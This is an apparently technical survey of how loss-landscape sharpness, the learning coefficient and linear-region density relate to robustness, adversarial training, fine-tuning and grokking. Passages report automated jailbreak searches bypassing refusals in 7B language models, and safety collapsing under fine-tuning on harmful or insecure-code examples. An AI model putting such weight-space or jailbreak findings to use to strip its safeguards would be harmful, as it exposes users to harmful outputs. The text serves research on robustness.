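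One way to separate noise from flatness would be to keep a single sample but lower the learning rate until peak sharpness matched that of ordinary training. If the advantage on corrupted images remained, flatness could not be the whole explanation. The learning rate can affect robustness too, so the experiment would also need an ordinary network trained at the lower rate.

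## Adversarial inputs and later fine-tuning

Sharpness has not reliably predicted robustness to natural distribution shift, but it might better predict robustness to adversarial inputs and later fine-tuning. An attacker who alters an image looks for the small change that does the most damage, and worst-case sharpness is measured by a similar search over small changes to the weights. Some changes to inputs are also equivalent to changes in the weights. Fine-tuning is an even closer match because it changes the weights directly.

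### The landscape of the robust loss

The standard defence against adversarial inputs is adversarial training. It alters each training example $x_i$ to raise its loss, then trains the network on the altered version $x_i'$:

$$\min_w \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|\le\epsilon}\ell\big(f_w(x_i'),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits the size of the alteration. The robust loss is the average loss on altered examples, and it has its own landscape over the weights $w$.

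Adversarially trained networks overfit badly. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), a ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 correctly classified 84% of attacked training images but only 43% of attacked test images. Accuracy on attacked test images peaked at epoch 103. The landscape of the loss on attacked images was very flat until then and became sharper afterwards, as the gap between training and test accuracy widened. Several improved versions of adversarial training had both flatter landscapes and smaller gaps.

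Earlier researchers looked for this link but missed it because they reused adversarial inputs designed for the original weights. An input that fools one network may not fool another with slightly different weights, so the attack has to be rerun at every point on the loss landscape.

The paper's remedy, adversarial weight perturbation, is close to sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) with adversarial inputs. Each training step first alters each example in the batch separately to raise its loss, then takes a SAM-like step on the altered batch. In that step, the whole batch shares one loss-raising weight change, which in each layer can be at most a fixed fraction of the norm of that layer's weights. The method improved several kinds of adversarial training.

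A flat landscape narrowed the gap between training and test, but this improved robustness only when the network had also learned to resist attacks on its training data. Stopping training early gave the flattest landscape and the smallest gap of all the methods compared, but not the highest accuracy on attacked test images, because the network had reached only about 60% accuracy on attacked training images.

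*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) replaced visual comparisons with measurements of how much the robust loss rises when the weights change. The change to each layer was limited in proportion to the norm of its weights, so rescaling layers does not affect the result. The limit for random changes was as high as 50% of that norm, but in adversarial directions the loss rose quickly even at 0.5%.

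Across many versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, flatter networks had a lower robust loss on test images. The relationship was stronger when flatness was measured with random changes to the weights than with worst-case changes. The largest Hessian eigenvalue did not correlate with robustness at all. For one network it was 1,990, and rescaling the weights changed it to 505 or 7,936 without affecting robustness.

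This evidence is more consistent than the evidence on sharpness and natural shift, but it has two weaknesses. First, a network's confidence affects both its robust loss and its measured flatness. A less confident network has a lower loss on the images it gets wrong, and its loss can change less when the weights move. Stutz and colleagues found that training with softened or partly wrong labels lowered the robust loss without a similar fall in the error rate. Second, they measured flatness on attacked test images, and anyone who has those can measure robustness directly, so the result is more useful for explaining robustness than for predicting it.

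The explanation is also incomplete. In the plots, a network trained with adversarial weight perturbation looked flat in random directions but particularly sharp in adversarial ones, the directions the method was supposed to flatten.

### The uncanny valley

In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) report a contrary result, which they call the uncanny valley. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, adversarial examples can lie in flat regions where the model is confidently wrong.

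The earlier two-class model, whose loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$ when the margin in favour of the correct class is $z$, shows how this is possible. If the model also has a parameter that is simply added to the margin, the curvature of the loss with respect to that parameter is

$$\sigma(z)\,\big(1-\sigma(z)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose an attack lowers the margin from 5 to −5. The curvature rises from 0.007 to 0.25 where the decision flips, then falls back to 0.007, so it is equally low for a confident right answer and a confident wrong one.

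Walter and colleagues conclude that flatness implies robustness locally but not globally. A small change to the input may be harmless, while a larger one crosses the sharp region and reaches a flat one beyond it. Chen and colleagues agree, and point out that no useful classifier can be flat everywhere, because its output has to change somewhere. They argue that local flatness is more useful against fine-tuning, which usually changes the weights only slightly.

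Because of the uncanny valley, low curvature at a particular input is weak evidence about whether the model's answer there is right. This is consistent with the correlation that Stutz and colleagues found, because they compared networks using averages over many images.

### Equally accurate models with different sharpness

Stutz and colleagues warn that the flatness of the loss measured without attacks need not correlate with adversarial robustness. In September 2026, however, Liu and colleagues reported that flatter loss accompanied greater robustness in eight matched comparisons of image classifiers. They were studying whether training with less compute makes models more vulnerable.

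The study examined two ways to train with less data. One trains on a small set of the most valuable images, as estimated by how much each image helps a simple classifier. The other fine-tunes a pre-trained network instead of training one from scratch. Each comparison used amounts of data chosen to give both models almost the same test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, for example, 1,180 high-value images and 5,000 low-value images both gave about 48%.

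The researchers then attacked each test image in 40 small steps and counted the steps at which the model still classified it correctly. In the table, the arrows point from the method that needs more compute to the one that needs less.

| Dataset and network | Comparison | Sharpness | Average number of correct steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Low-value → high-value images | 0.041 → 0.059 | 3.9 → 1.3 |
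| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | From scratch → pre-trained | 0.031 → 0.133 | 3.6 → 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Swin transformer | Low-value → high-value images | 0.017 → 0.019 | 0.7 → 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Swin transformer | From scratch → pre-trained | 0.001 → 0.037 | 3.2 → 0.1 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | Low-value → high-value images | 0.055 → 0.060 | 20.9 → 10.5 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | From scratch → pre-trained | 0.051 → 0.120 | 14.0 → 3.6 |
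| PubFig83 (faces), ResNet-18 | Low-value → high-value images | 0.123 → 0.148 | 2.3 → 1.3 |
| PubFig83 (faces), ResNet-18 | From scratch → pre-trained | 0.135 → 0.255 | 1.8 → 0.4 |

The sharper model was less robust in every comparison. Because the models' accuracies were matched, the sharper model was not simply worse at the task. But the difference in sharpness did not predict the difference in robustness well. On TinyImageNet, the sharper model was only 9% sharper but half as robust. Sharpness also failed to rank models by robustness across datasets, since the TinyImageNet models were sharper than the Swin transformers but far more robust.

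Confidence may again explain part of the pattern. Liu and colleagues measured sharpness on test images, and the models misclassified between 26% and 65% of them. Larger logits make the loss steeper on a misclassified image, so an overconfident model looks sharper. On correctly classified training images, greater confidence makes a model look flatter. The models trained with less compute were usually more overconfident, but the pre-trained TinyImageNet model was less overconfident than its counterpart, yet still sharper and less robust.

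Liu and colleagues also compared models trained on selected images with models trained on all the available data, this time without matching accuracy. Selection usually produced a sharper and less robust model. However, the model trained on 3,000 selected face images was flatter than the full-data model (0.130 against 0.155) but withstood fewer attack steps (1.3 against 3.3).

Their language-model comparison is harder to interpret because the models differ in their whole training process. It used three existing models with seven billion parameters. The Instruct model had conventional post-training, while SimpleRL and PRIME went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning. The Instruct model was by far the flattest. It solved 89% of a set of adversarially altered maths problems, and the other two solved 82%. An automated search for prompts that bypass refusals succeeded on 92% of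 harmful requests against the Instruct model and on at least 99% against the others. But the extra post-training may have made the Instruct model refuse more reliably for reasons unrelated to flatness.

### Basins in language models

The most detailed evidence on changed weights comes from the basins that Chen and colleagues found in language models. They tested seven- and eight-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral on general knowledge, maths, coding and refusing harmful requests. They repeated the tests as they moved the weights along a random direction. Distance here means the noise scale, which is the standard deviation of the change to each weight.

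Qwen2.5-7B's scores for general knowledge and maths did not change up to a noise scale of 0.0015. Its coding score fell from 0.88 with no noise to 0.80 at 0.003 and 0.74 at 0.004, then collapsed to 0.11 at 0.0055 and zero at 0.006. The floor of the coding basin therefore slopes slightly before the edge.

A pass-or-fail score can hide small changes in a model's probabilities, which probably explains some of the flatness. Chen and colleagues argue that this is only part of the explanation, because noise often changed the wording of an answer but not its substance. For example, noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B all refused a request to help break into a government database, but they worded their refusals differently.

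The basins grew with model size. A Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters had no clear basin, and its scores declined smoothly. The 7-billion-parameter model had a distinct basin, and the basin of the 32-billion-parameter model was nearly twice as wide. The noise was not scaled to the weights, so rescaling layers could change these widths. The exact width of the safety basin is also unclear, because the paper gives it as a noise scale of 0.003, 0.01 or 0.03 in different places.

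Chen and colleagues searched for the worst-case direction using gradient steps and gave the change the same total length as the random noise. Every capability had already collapsed at the smallest distance they plotted, so the result shows that very harmful directions exist, but not how small a change would cause the collapse.

### Flat in almost every direction

A wide basin and a fragile model are compatible because of the number of dimensions. Noise with a scale of 0.003 changes each of seven billion weights by only about 0.003, but the total length of the change is

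$$0.003\times\sqrt{7\times10^9}\approx 251.$$

That length is spread over seven billion perpendicular directions, so the noise typically moves the model by only 0.003 along any one direction chosen in advance.

Suppose that the model fails if its weights move more than 0.01 in one particular direction, and that no other direction matters. Random noise of this scale will break about 0.04% of noisy copies. With a hundred such boundaries in perpendicular directions, about 96% of noisy copies will still work. But anyone who knows one of the harmful directions can break the model by moving its weights just over 0.01 in that direction, a distance 25,000 times shorter than the noise.

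Average-case flatness is good evidence that a model will tolerate random errors in its weights. Fine-tuning is different because it follows a gradient, so it moves the weights in a direction chosen for its effect on the model's behaviour. Testing more random directions will not reveal the harmful ones, because almost all random directions are nearly perpendicular to them.

### A guarantee from random noise

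Chen and colleagues nevertheless derive a worst-case guarantee from average-case measurements, using a technique called randomised smoothing. They replace the model with a noisy version, which adds fresh Gaussian noise of scale $\sigma$ to the weights before it answers. Let $p$ be this version's average score, between 0 and 1. If fine-tuning then moves the weights a distance $\Delta$ in any direction, the new average score is at least

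$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which the landscape scores 1 on one side of a single flat boundary and 0 on the other, and fine-tuning moves the weights straight toward the boundary. If the noisy model scores 0.9, the boundary must be $1.28\sigma$ away, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. After a move of $\Delta$, the boundary is $1.28\sigma-\Delta$ away, and the formula gives the share of noisy copies still on the side that scores 1. On any other landscape with the same starting score, the noisy model does at least as well after a move of the same size.

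The guarantee holds for every kind of fine-tuning, including fine-tuning on harmful examples, but it covers a tiny distance. With $\sigma=0.003$ and $p=0.9$, the guaranteed score is 0.61 after a move of 0.003 and 0.02 after a move of 0.01. Chen and colleagues measured how far real fine-tuning moves a model:

| Change to the model | Distance moved |
|---|---|
| Brief fine-tuning on harmful examples | 0.07 |
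| One epoch on general instructions, low learning rate | 0.25 |
| One epoch on general instructions, higher learning rate | 3.1 |
| Official long-context version of Qwen2.5-7B | 152 |
| Random noise of scale 0.003, for comparison | 251 |

All of these moves are well outside the guaranteed region, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The guarantee grows in proportion to the noise scale $\sigma$, but $\sigma$ would have to be about 800 times larger to guarantee even a score of 0.5 after the 3.1 move.

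Chen and colleagues also apply the formula to inputs by treating a replaced token (a word or part of a word) as a change to the model's first layer. This works for tokens with nearly identical internal representations, such as the same word with and without a leading space. Few substitutions change the representation so little, and they present this result only as a heuristic.

### The direction of fine-tuning

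All the fine-tuning distances in the table are shorter than the noise, so Chen and colleagues place these models inside the basin and conjecture that benign fine-tuning there preserves existing abilities. But their plots show that direction also matters. The safety basin was about as wide in the direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its official long-context version as in a random direction, but it was narrower in the direction of fine-tuning on general instructions. In the direction of fine-tuning on harmful examples, safety collapsed quickly while the other abilities remained intact.

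They found a similar difference for emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write code with hidden security flaws also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The safety basin was much narrower in the direction of insecure code than in the direction of secure code, though general knowledge was about equally stable in both. This describes the failure geometrically but does not explain why fine-tuning on insecure code moves the model towards the edge of the basin.

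Liu and colleagues tested whether sharper models forget more. They fine-tuned the three language models on film reviews and measured their average score on seven maths benchmarks before and after. They also rounded each original model's weights to four bits, which changes every weight slightly.

| Model | Sharpness on maths problems | Original score | After fine-tuning on film reviews | After four-bit rounding |
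|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 0.06 | 56.1 | 55.2 | 56.0 |
| SimpleRL | 0.91 | 53.9 | 47.5 | 51.8 |
| PRIME | 0.56 | 53.7 | 20.8 | 47.8 |

The flattest model degraded the least in both tests, consistent with the hypothesis, but the sharper of the other two models was much more stable than the flatter one. A comparison of three models that differ in many ways is weak evidence for any general relationship.

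Chen and colleagues infer from the growth of basins that larger models should be more robust to fine-tuning, but Liu and colleagues' results do not support this. When they repeated the film-review experiment with 32-billion-parameter models, SimpleRL lost 14.4 points, up from 6.3 at seven billion, and the Instruct model lost 3.3, up from 0.9. The smaller Instruct model was a maths specialist and the larger one was not, so the difference between those two may not be due to size alone.

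### Enlarging the basin

Chen and colleagues also tried to make basins larger with a training method called GO. At each step, it adds Gaussian noise to the weights, computes the gradient at the noisy weights, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This directly lowers the average loss under noise, whereas SAM tries to lower the loss at the worst nearby point.

They pre-trained small language models (127 million parameters) using GO, SAM, ordinary training with the AdamW optimizer, and a form of dropout that adds noise to activations. They then fine-tuned each model on four other datasets and measured its loss on the original text. The table gives the loss (lower is better) before any change, under the strongest noise tested, and at the greatest fine-tuning distance tested.

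| Training | Before any change | Under noise | After fine-tuning on web text | On maths | On code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.05 | 7.41 | 8.53 | 7.64 | 8.07 |
| SAM, small radius | 3.06 | 6.62 | 8.64 | 8.10 | 8.21 |
| SAM, large radius | 3.08 | 5.01 | 8.26 | 5.88 | 5.55 |
| Noisy dropout, weaker setting | 3.06 | 4.97 | 10.42 | 11.79 | 11.72 |
| GO | 3.11 | 3.52 | 6.69 | 4.57 | 5.18 |

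GO widened the basin a great deal and led to the least forgetting at this distance, though its initial loss was slightly higher. Chen and colleagues conclude that resistance to noise translates directly into resistance to forgetting, but the other rows do not support this. Models trained with the weaker dropout setting or the small-radius version of SAM withstood noise better than ordinarily trained models, yet forgot more than they did. GO may therefore help for some reason besides its wider basin.

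The experiment also casts doubt on the premise that benign fine-tuning should do less harm than random noise. At these distances, fine-tuning moved the weights only about a hundredth as far as the noise did, yet it raised the loss of the ordinarily trained model more.

GO helped less in a longer run, which had 300,000 steps of pre-training followed by fine-tuning on general instructions. Fine-tuning raised the loss on the original text from 2.94 to 3.49 with ordinary training and from 2.97 to 3.37 with GO. GO did not noticeably slow learning of the new task. After fine-tuning, however, the ordinarily trained model scored higher on three of the six other benchmarks, including common-sense reasoning and school science questions. Chen and colleagues have not tried the method on larger models, and they leave open whether basins become easier or harder to enlarge as models grow.

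## The learning coefficient as a measure of complexity

The learning coefficient depends on the volume of near-optimal parameters rather than on curvature, so it remains informative where the curvature is zero. It comes from singular learning theory, in which a lower coefficient means a simpler solution. The theory explains why Bayesian learning favours simple solutions, but a simple solution is not necessarily robust to distribution shift.

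### Degenerate minima

A minimum is degenerate if the Hessian has an eigenvalue of zero there. The two-weight network $f(x)=uvx$ has a curve of such minima, because moving along $uv=1$ leaves the function unchanged. In larger networks, the weights can vary in many more ways without changing the function. If a hidden unit's outgoing weight is zero, for example, its incoming weights can take any value. If two hidden units have identical incoming weights, their total outgoing weight can be split between them in any proportion.

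The tutorial *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* explains why we can't always measure a model's complexity by counting only the parameters that make a difference. If the loss is $w^4$, its second derivative at the minimum is zero, so a count of effective parameters based on the Hessian would be zero. Yet $w$ does affect the loss, though more weakly near the minimum than it would if the loss were $w^2$.

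### Counting near-optimal parameters

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, take a minimum $w^*$ and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. In the simplest case, when $\epsilon$ is small,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient, "local" because it describes one minimum. In some cases the formula also includes a power of $\log \epsilon$. The loss here is the expected loss over the data distribution, not the average over the training examples.

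With one parameter, the volume is the width of an interval. For the loss $w^2$, the parameters whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum run from $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$.

| Loss | Second derivative at the minimum | Width of the interval | Width at $\epsilon=0.01$ | Width at $\epsilon=0.0001$ | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 2 | $2\,\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1/2 |
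| $100w^2$ | 200 | $0.2\,\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 0.02 | 0.002 | 1/2 |
| $w^4$ | 0 | $2\,\epsilon^{1/4}$ | 0.63 | 0.2 | 1/4 |

The hundredfold difference in curvature between the two parabolas changes the constant $c$ but not the exponent. For $w^4$, the interval of near-optimal parameters shrinks more slowly as the tolerance decreases, so it is wider at small tolerances.

The coefficient is also the number of extra bits needed to specify a near-optimal parameter each time the tolerance halves. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber counted the bits at a given tolerance, whereas the coefficient measures how fast that count grows as the tolerance shrinks. For a quadratic bowl in $d$ dimensions the coefficient is $d/2$, so $2\lambda$ acts as an effective number of parameters. With two parameters, the loss $w_1^2+w_2^2$ has a coefficient of 1 and $w_1^2w_2^4$ has a coefficient of 1/4.

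Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves the coefficient unchanged, which solves the rescaling problem. In the two-weight network, the coefficient is 1/2 at both $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$, although the second point is fifty times sharper.

The disadvantage is that the coefficient is the same for the steep parabola and the shallow one, even though the same change in $w$ raises the loss a hundred times more in the steep one. Sharpness is therefore the better guide to how well a model will tolerate noise of a fixed size in its weights.

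### The trade between fit and simplicity

The learning coefficient matters in singular learning theory because of its role in Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution over parameters and gives more weight to parameters that predict the data well, which produces the posterior distribution. A region of parameters can have a high posterior probability because its best parameters fit very well or because it contains many parameters that fit almost as well as the best ones.

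The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of its total weight, so a lower free energy means a higher probability. After $n$ training examples, it is approximately

$$F_n \approx n\,L_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n,$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss on the training examples. The cost of a poor fit grows in proportion to $n$, but the cost of complexity grows only with its logarithm.

Suppose that a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and a learning coefficient of 10, and a complex one has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 50. With 10,000 examples, their free energies are about 1,192 and 1,461, so the posterior puts much more probability on the simple solution. With 100,000 examples, the free energies are about 11,115 and 10,576, so the posterior puts much more probability on the complex one. The two free energies are equal at about 43,000 examples.

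If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower coefficient has more posterior weight given enough examples, but the constants the formula omits can matter even when there are many examples. With a uniform prior, the region around the minimum of $w^2$ has ten times the posterior weight of the region around that of $100w^2$, however many examples there are. The region for $w^4$ has about ten times the weight of the one for $w^2$ at 10,000 examples and about a hundred times at 100 million. At 10,000 examples, then, a hundredfold difference in curvature affects the weight about as much as the change in exponent does.

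The theory also connects the coefficient to test error. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) cites Watanabe's result that a Bayesian learner's expected loss on new data from the training distribution exceeds the best achievable loss by about $\lambda/n$. For a coefficient of 50 and 10,000 training examples, the difference is about 0.005.

### Estimating the coefficient

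Nobody can measure the volume directly in a large network, so Lau and colleagues estimate the coefficient by sampling. They start at the trained weights $w^*$ and take many small steps. Each step follows the gradient on a small batch of examples, adds random noise, and pulls the weights back towards $w^*$. They then compare the average loss along the path with the loss at the start:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\log n}\,\Big(\text{average of } L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\Big).$$

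With 10,000 examples, an average rise of 0.02 gives an estimate of about 22.

This estimate resembles average-case sharpness, but the noise adapts to the landscape. The sampler moves further across a shallow parabola than across a steep one, and the average rise in loss is the same for both. If we ignore the pull towards $w^*$, the formula gives exactly 1/2 for both $w^2$ and $100w^2$, and 1/4 for $w^4$. Average-case sharpness applies the same noise everywhere, so it is a hundred times greater for $100w^2$ than for $w^2$.

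Computing gradients on small batches makes the method computationally feasible but removes the formal guarantee that the sampling is unbiased, so Furman and Lau checked its estimates against other values. In a small ReLU network, the estimates nearly matched those of a slower method that uses all the data at every step. In deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear units, they matched known theoretical values for models of up to 100 million parameters. This suggests that the method works on large models, but the same check was not possible for the deep nonlinear networks used in practice, because their theoretical values were not known.

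The estimate also depends on the chosen step size and strength of pull. Furman and Lau found that it was invariant to rescaling, as the true coefficient is, only if they adjusted the steps suitably. If the trained network is not at a minimum, the sampler may find lower losses nearby and produce a negative estimate, although the true coefficient is never negative.

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that larger learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates of the learning coefficient and higher test accuracy. As with sharpness, the learning rate may be a common cause of both, so these results don't show that the coefficient would predict accuracy among models trained with the same settings.

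### From training data to behaviour

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the theory to argue that AI alignment requires understanding how data shape a model. In their account, the data determine the loss landscape, and the landscape influences which internal algorithm training finds. That algorithm determines how the model behaves on unfamiliar inputs, but tests on familiar inputs may not reveal which algorithm the model has learned. Most current alignment methods, such as fine-tuning on selected examples or human preferences, affect the algorithm only indirectly, by changing the data.

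Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues are concerned that a shortcut may be simpler than the behaviour developers want. Suppose developers give a model thousands of pages of guidance, and only the intended behaviour fits all of it. That behaviour may require many exceptions and subtle distinctions, while a shortcut fits almost all the guidance with fewer effective parameters. If the shortcut were the simple solution in the numerical example, a Bayesian learner would prefer the shortcut until it had seen about 43,000 examples. They add that compressing a model to run on a phone or robot also gives up accuracy for simplicity, which could make the problem worse.

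They argue that when the intended behaviour is complex, a low learning coefficient may mean that the model has learned a shortcut. They therefore do not treat a low coefficient as a sign of robustness.

Ordinary training is not Bayesian, so the argument also needs evidence that such training makes a similar trade-off. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues with transformers that learned linear regression from examples in their input. Training first approached a solution with a lower estimated coefficient, then settled on one with a higher estimate. The theory predicts this order if more training acts like more data. Simplicity was an advantage in this case, however, because the simple solution generalised and the complex one memorised.

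Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also argue against relying on trial and error alone. They note that early engineers built steam engines without much theory, but accidents at higher pressures and temperatures eventually made thermodynamics necessary for safety. The analogy supports studying how models generalise, but not using the learning coefficient in particular to do so. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also concede that the level of understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

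### Choosing between two rules

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tested whether they could use the coefficient to control which solution a model learns. They trained small transformers to judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as `))((`, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. Two rules therefore fit all the training data. The Nested rule accepts only correctly nested strings, while the Equal-Count rule accepts any string with as many opening brackets as closing ones.

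The omitted strings form a shifted test set. A model that follows Nested rejects them and has accuracy near 1, while one that follows Equal-Count accepts them and has accuracy near 0.

Both rules can reach zero training loss, so the free-energy formula favours the one with the lower coefficient. Wang and Murfet estimated how each coefficient would change if a given training example became more common. They then looked for examples that would raise one coefficient much more than the other.

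To make Nested more complex, they chose "almost nested" strings, which are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. To make Equal-Count more complex, they chose "almost equal" strings, which have two extra brackets of one kind, and in which more brackets have closed than opened at most points. They added one type or the other to the training data and trained 100 new models on each resulting dataset.

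| Training data | Effect on the coefficients | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | Rose for Nested, hardly changed for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | Fell for both, but much more for Nested | 0.497 |

With more almost-nested strings, all 100 models learned Equal-Count. The almost-equal strings had the intended effect on accuracy but failed to raise the learning coefficient for Equal-Count. Wang and Murfet suggest that their method may be inaccurate for changes of this size because it assumes very small changes to the data.

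In both cases, accuracy moved in the direction predicted by the change in relative complexity. This is evidence that the coefficient helps determine which solution training finds. But the added strings could also influence the model more directly. An almost-nested string looks correct until the end, so counting brackets is an easy way to reject it. Someone might have guessed, without knowing about the learning coefficient, that adding such strings would encourage counting. The experiment would be more convincing if it compared strings chosen by the coefficient with strings chosen by intuition.

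It also gives no reason to prefer simple solutions. When Wang and Murfet made Nested relatively more complex, every model learned a rule that failed on almost all the omitted strings. They could steer the models towards Nested only because they already had examples of models that followed each rule and knew which rule they wanted.

### Grokking

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) interpret grokking, the delayed jump in test accuracy, as a move from a complex basin, where the network memorises the data, to a simpler one, where it generalises. They trained small networks to add numbers modulo a prime $p$, where the result wraps around to zero at $p$, and tested them on pairs left out of training.

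Averaged over 100 random seeds with $p=53$, the estimated coefficient rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on the held-out pairs improved sharply. Training accuracy hardly changed during this time. The estimate therefore provides information about generalisation that training accuracy does not, although it too uses only training data.

The Hessian trace, which measures sharpness, behaved like the learning coefficient until the network had generalised. After that, the network's accuracy had levelled off, but the coefficient continued to fall while the trace rose. Cullen and colleagues suggest that further training removed unnecessary complexity from the network while making the loss steeper in the directions that still mattered.

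The paper's measurements support the basin interpretation better than its formulas do, since the formulas do not establish that the generalising basin is simpler. For $K$ hidden units, they give a coefficient of at most $pK/2$ for the memorising solution and $K(3p-1)/2$ for a typical generalising one. With $p=53$ and 1,024 hidden units, these are about 27,000 and 81,000, so the generalising solution appears more complex. The figures are not directly comparable, because the memorising formula treats the first layer's weights as fixed. A generalising solution that used fewer distinct units would also have a lower coefficient than the formula gives.

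*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* found that the basin shrank during grokking. This does not necessarily conflict with a falling learning coefficient, because the coefficient measures how quickly a basin's volume changes with the loss threshold, not the volume at one threshold. Both studies tested new examples of the same task, not a distribution shift.

### The basin-broadness debate

Alignment researchers had already tried to predict generalisation from the breadth of a minimum. *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* describes losing interest in this approach after examining the Hessian. One part of the Hessian describes how the loss depends on the network's outputs. For squared error, this part only measures how far the outputs are from their targets, which says little about generalisation. A more informative part describes how the outputs depend on the weights, but researchers can study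 that directly through the neural tangent kernel, which describes how training on one example affects the outputs for others.

A supporter of singular learning theory replied that the idea of broad basins is roughly right, but that second derivatives are the wrong way to measure breadth. The losses $w^4$, $w^6$ and $w^8$ all have a second derivative of zero at the minimum, but their learning coefficients are 1/4, 1/6 and 1/8.

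This reply improves the measure of breadth but does not explain why breadth should matter under a distribution shift. A broad region of low loss contains many networks that fit the training data, and those networks may behave very differently on other inputs.

### Finite data and inexact minima

The free-energy formula becomes accurate as the number of examples grows without limit. The supporter in the basin-broadness debate claimed that the formula's predictions already hold at about 200 examples. The later post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that the errors can be enormous in networks with many parameters, and that the number of examples needed to guarantee accuracy may grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

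The post also objects that tiny imperfections change the theoretical coefficient. In the loss $w^4+0.0001w^2$, the second term dominates only when $|w|$ is below 0.01, where the loss is below about $2\times10^{-8}$, but that is enough to make the true coefficient 1/2. With 10,000 examples, the sampling method would return a value close to 1/4. This value describes the landscape well at the scale that matters, although it is not the coefficient the theory defines.

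One of the post's main examples is modular addition, the task that Cullen and colleagues studied. According to the post, a different theory accurately predicts the free energy in this task, and most of the free energy does not come from the region around any one minimum. If so, the picture of two competing basins may be misleading for this task.

The post nevertheless praises the experiments that use the sampling estimate and says they don't depend on the infinite-data theory. On this view, the estimate is a useful measure of how the loss responds to noise, and its link to robustness needs to be tested, as it would for any other measure.

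### Dependence on the data and the architecture

The learning coefficient depends on the data distribution. In the earlier two-feature counterexample, the models $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both have a coefficient of 1/2 in training. If the features later vary independently and the correct answer is always $x_1$, the loss becomes $(w_1-1)^2+w_2^2$. The coefficient at $(1,0)$ is then 1, and $(0,1)$ is no longer a minimum. Since both models have the same coefficient in training, it can't be used to predict which one will remain a minimum.

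The learning coefficient also depends on how the architecture turns parameters into functions. For example, if a model always outputs the constant $w^3$ and the correct output is 0, the squared error is $w^6$ and the coefficient is 1/6. If the correct output is 1, the error is roughly a parabola near its minimum and the coefficient is 1/2. For a model that outputs $1+w^3$, the two values swap, although both models can produce exactly the same constants. The coefficient's invariance under smooth changes of coordinates doesn't apply here, because the cube root is not smooth at zero. Simplicity in this sense therefore helps only when the architecture gives the right functions low coefficients.

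*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* separately notes that the theory usually assumes training and test data come from the same distribution. *From SLT to AIT* (2025) tries to remove this restriction. It combines singular learning theory with algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of a computer program, and derives an upper bound on prediction error that also holds under distribution shift. The bound is for Bayesian learning, so applying it to an ordinary network requires the same assumption about training that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make.

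## The density of linear regions around an input

Unlike sharpness and the learning coefficient, linear-region density (which the papers below call "local complexity") concerns changes to the input, with the parameters fixed. This is closer to what happens under an attack or a distribution shift, but it means the measure does not describe the loss landscape. Calculating it requires neither labels nor a loss.

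### Counting regions

A ReLU unit is linear on either side of its threshold, so a network of such units is made of linear pieces. Take a network with one input and three hidden units, where $\phi(t)=\max(0,t)$:

$$f(x)=\phi(x)-2\phi(x-1)+\phi(x-2).$$

The units switch on at 0, 1 and 2, and these breakpoints divide the line into four regions.

| Region | Active units | $f(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | None | $0$ |
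| 0 to 1 | First | $x$ |
| 1 to 2 | First and second | $2-x$ |
| Above 2 | All three | $0$ |

There is only one linear region within 0.1 of the input 0.5, but there are three within 0.6 of it, from −0.1 to 1.1. With two inputs, each of these units would switch along a line instead of at a point, and with thousands of pixels the boundaries are high-dimensional surfaces.

Counting regions avoids the rescaling problem. Multiplying a unit's incoming weight and threshold by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 does not move its breakpoint.

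### Estimating the density in a trained network

An exact count is infeasible for a large network, so Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, count nearby boundaries instead:

1. Pick 25 random perpendicular directions and move a distance $r$ both ways along each, which gives 50 points around the input.
2. Pass the points through the network.
3. At each layer, count the units that are on for some points and off for others.
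4. Add up the counts over all layers.

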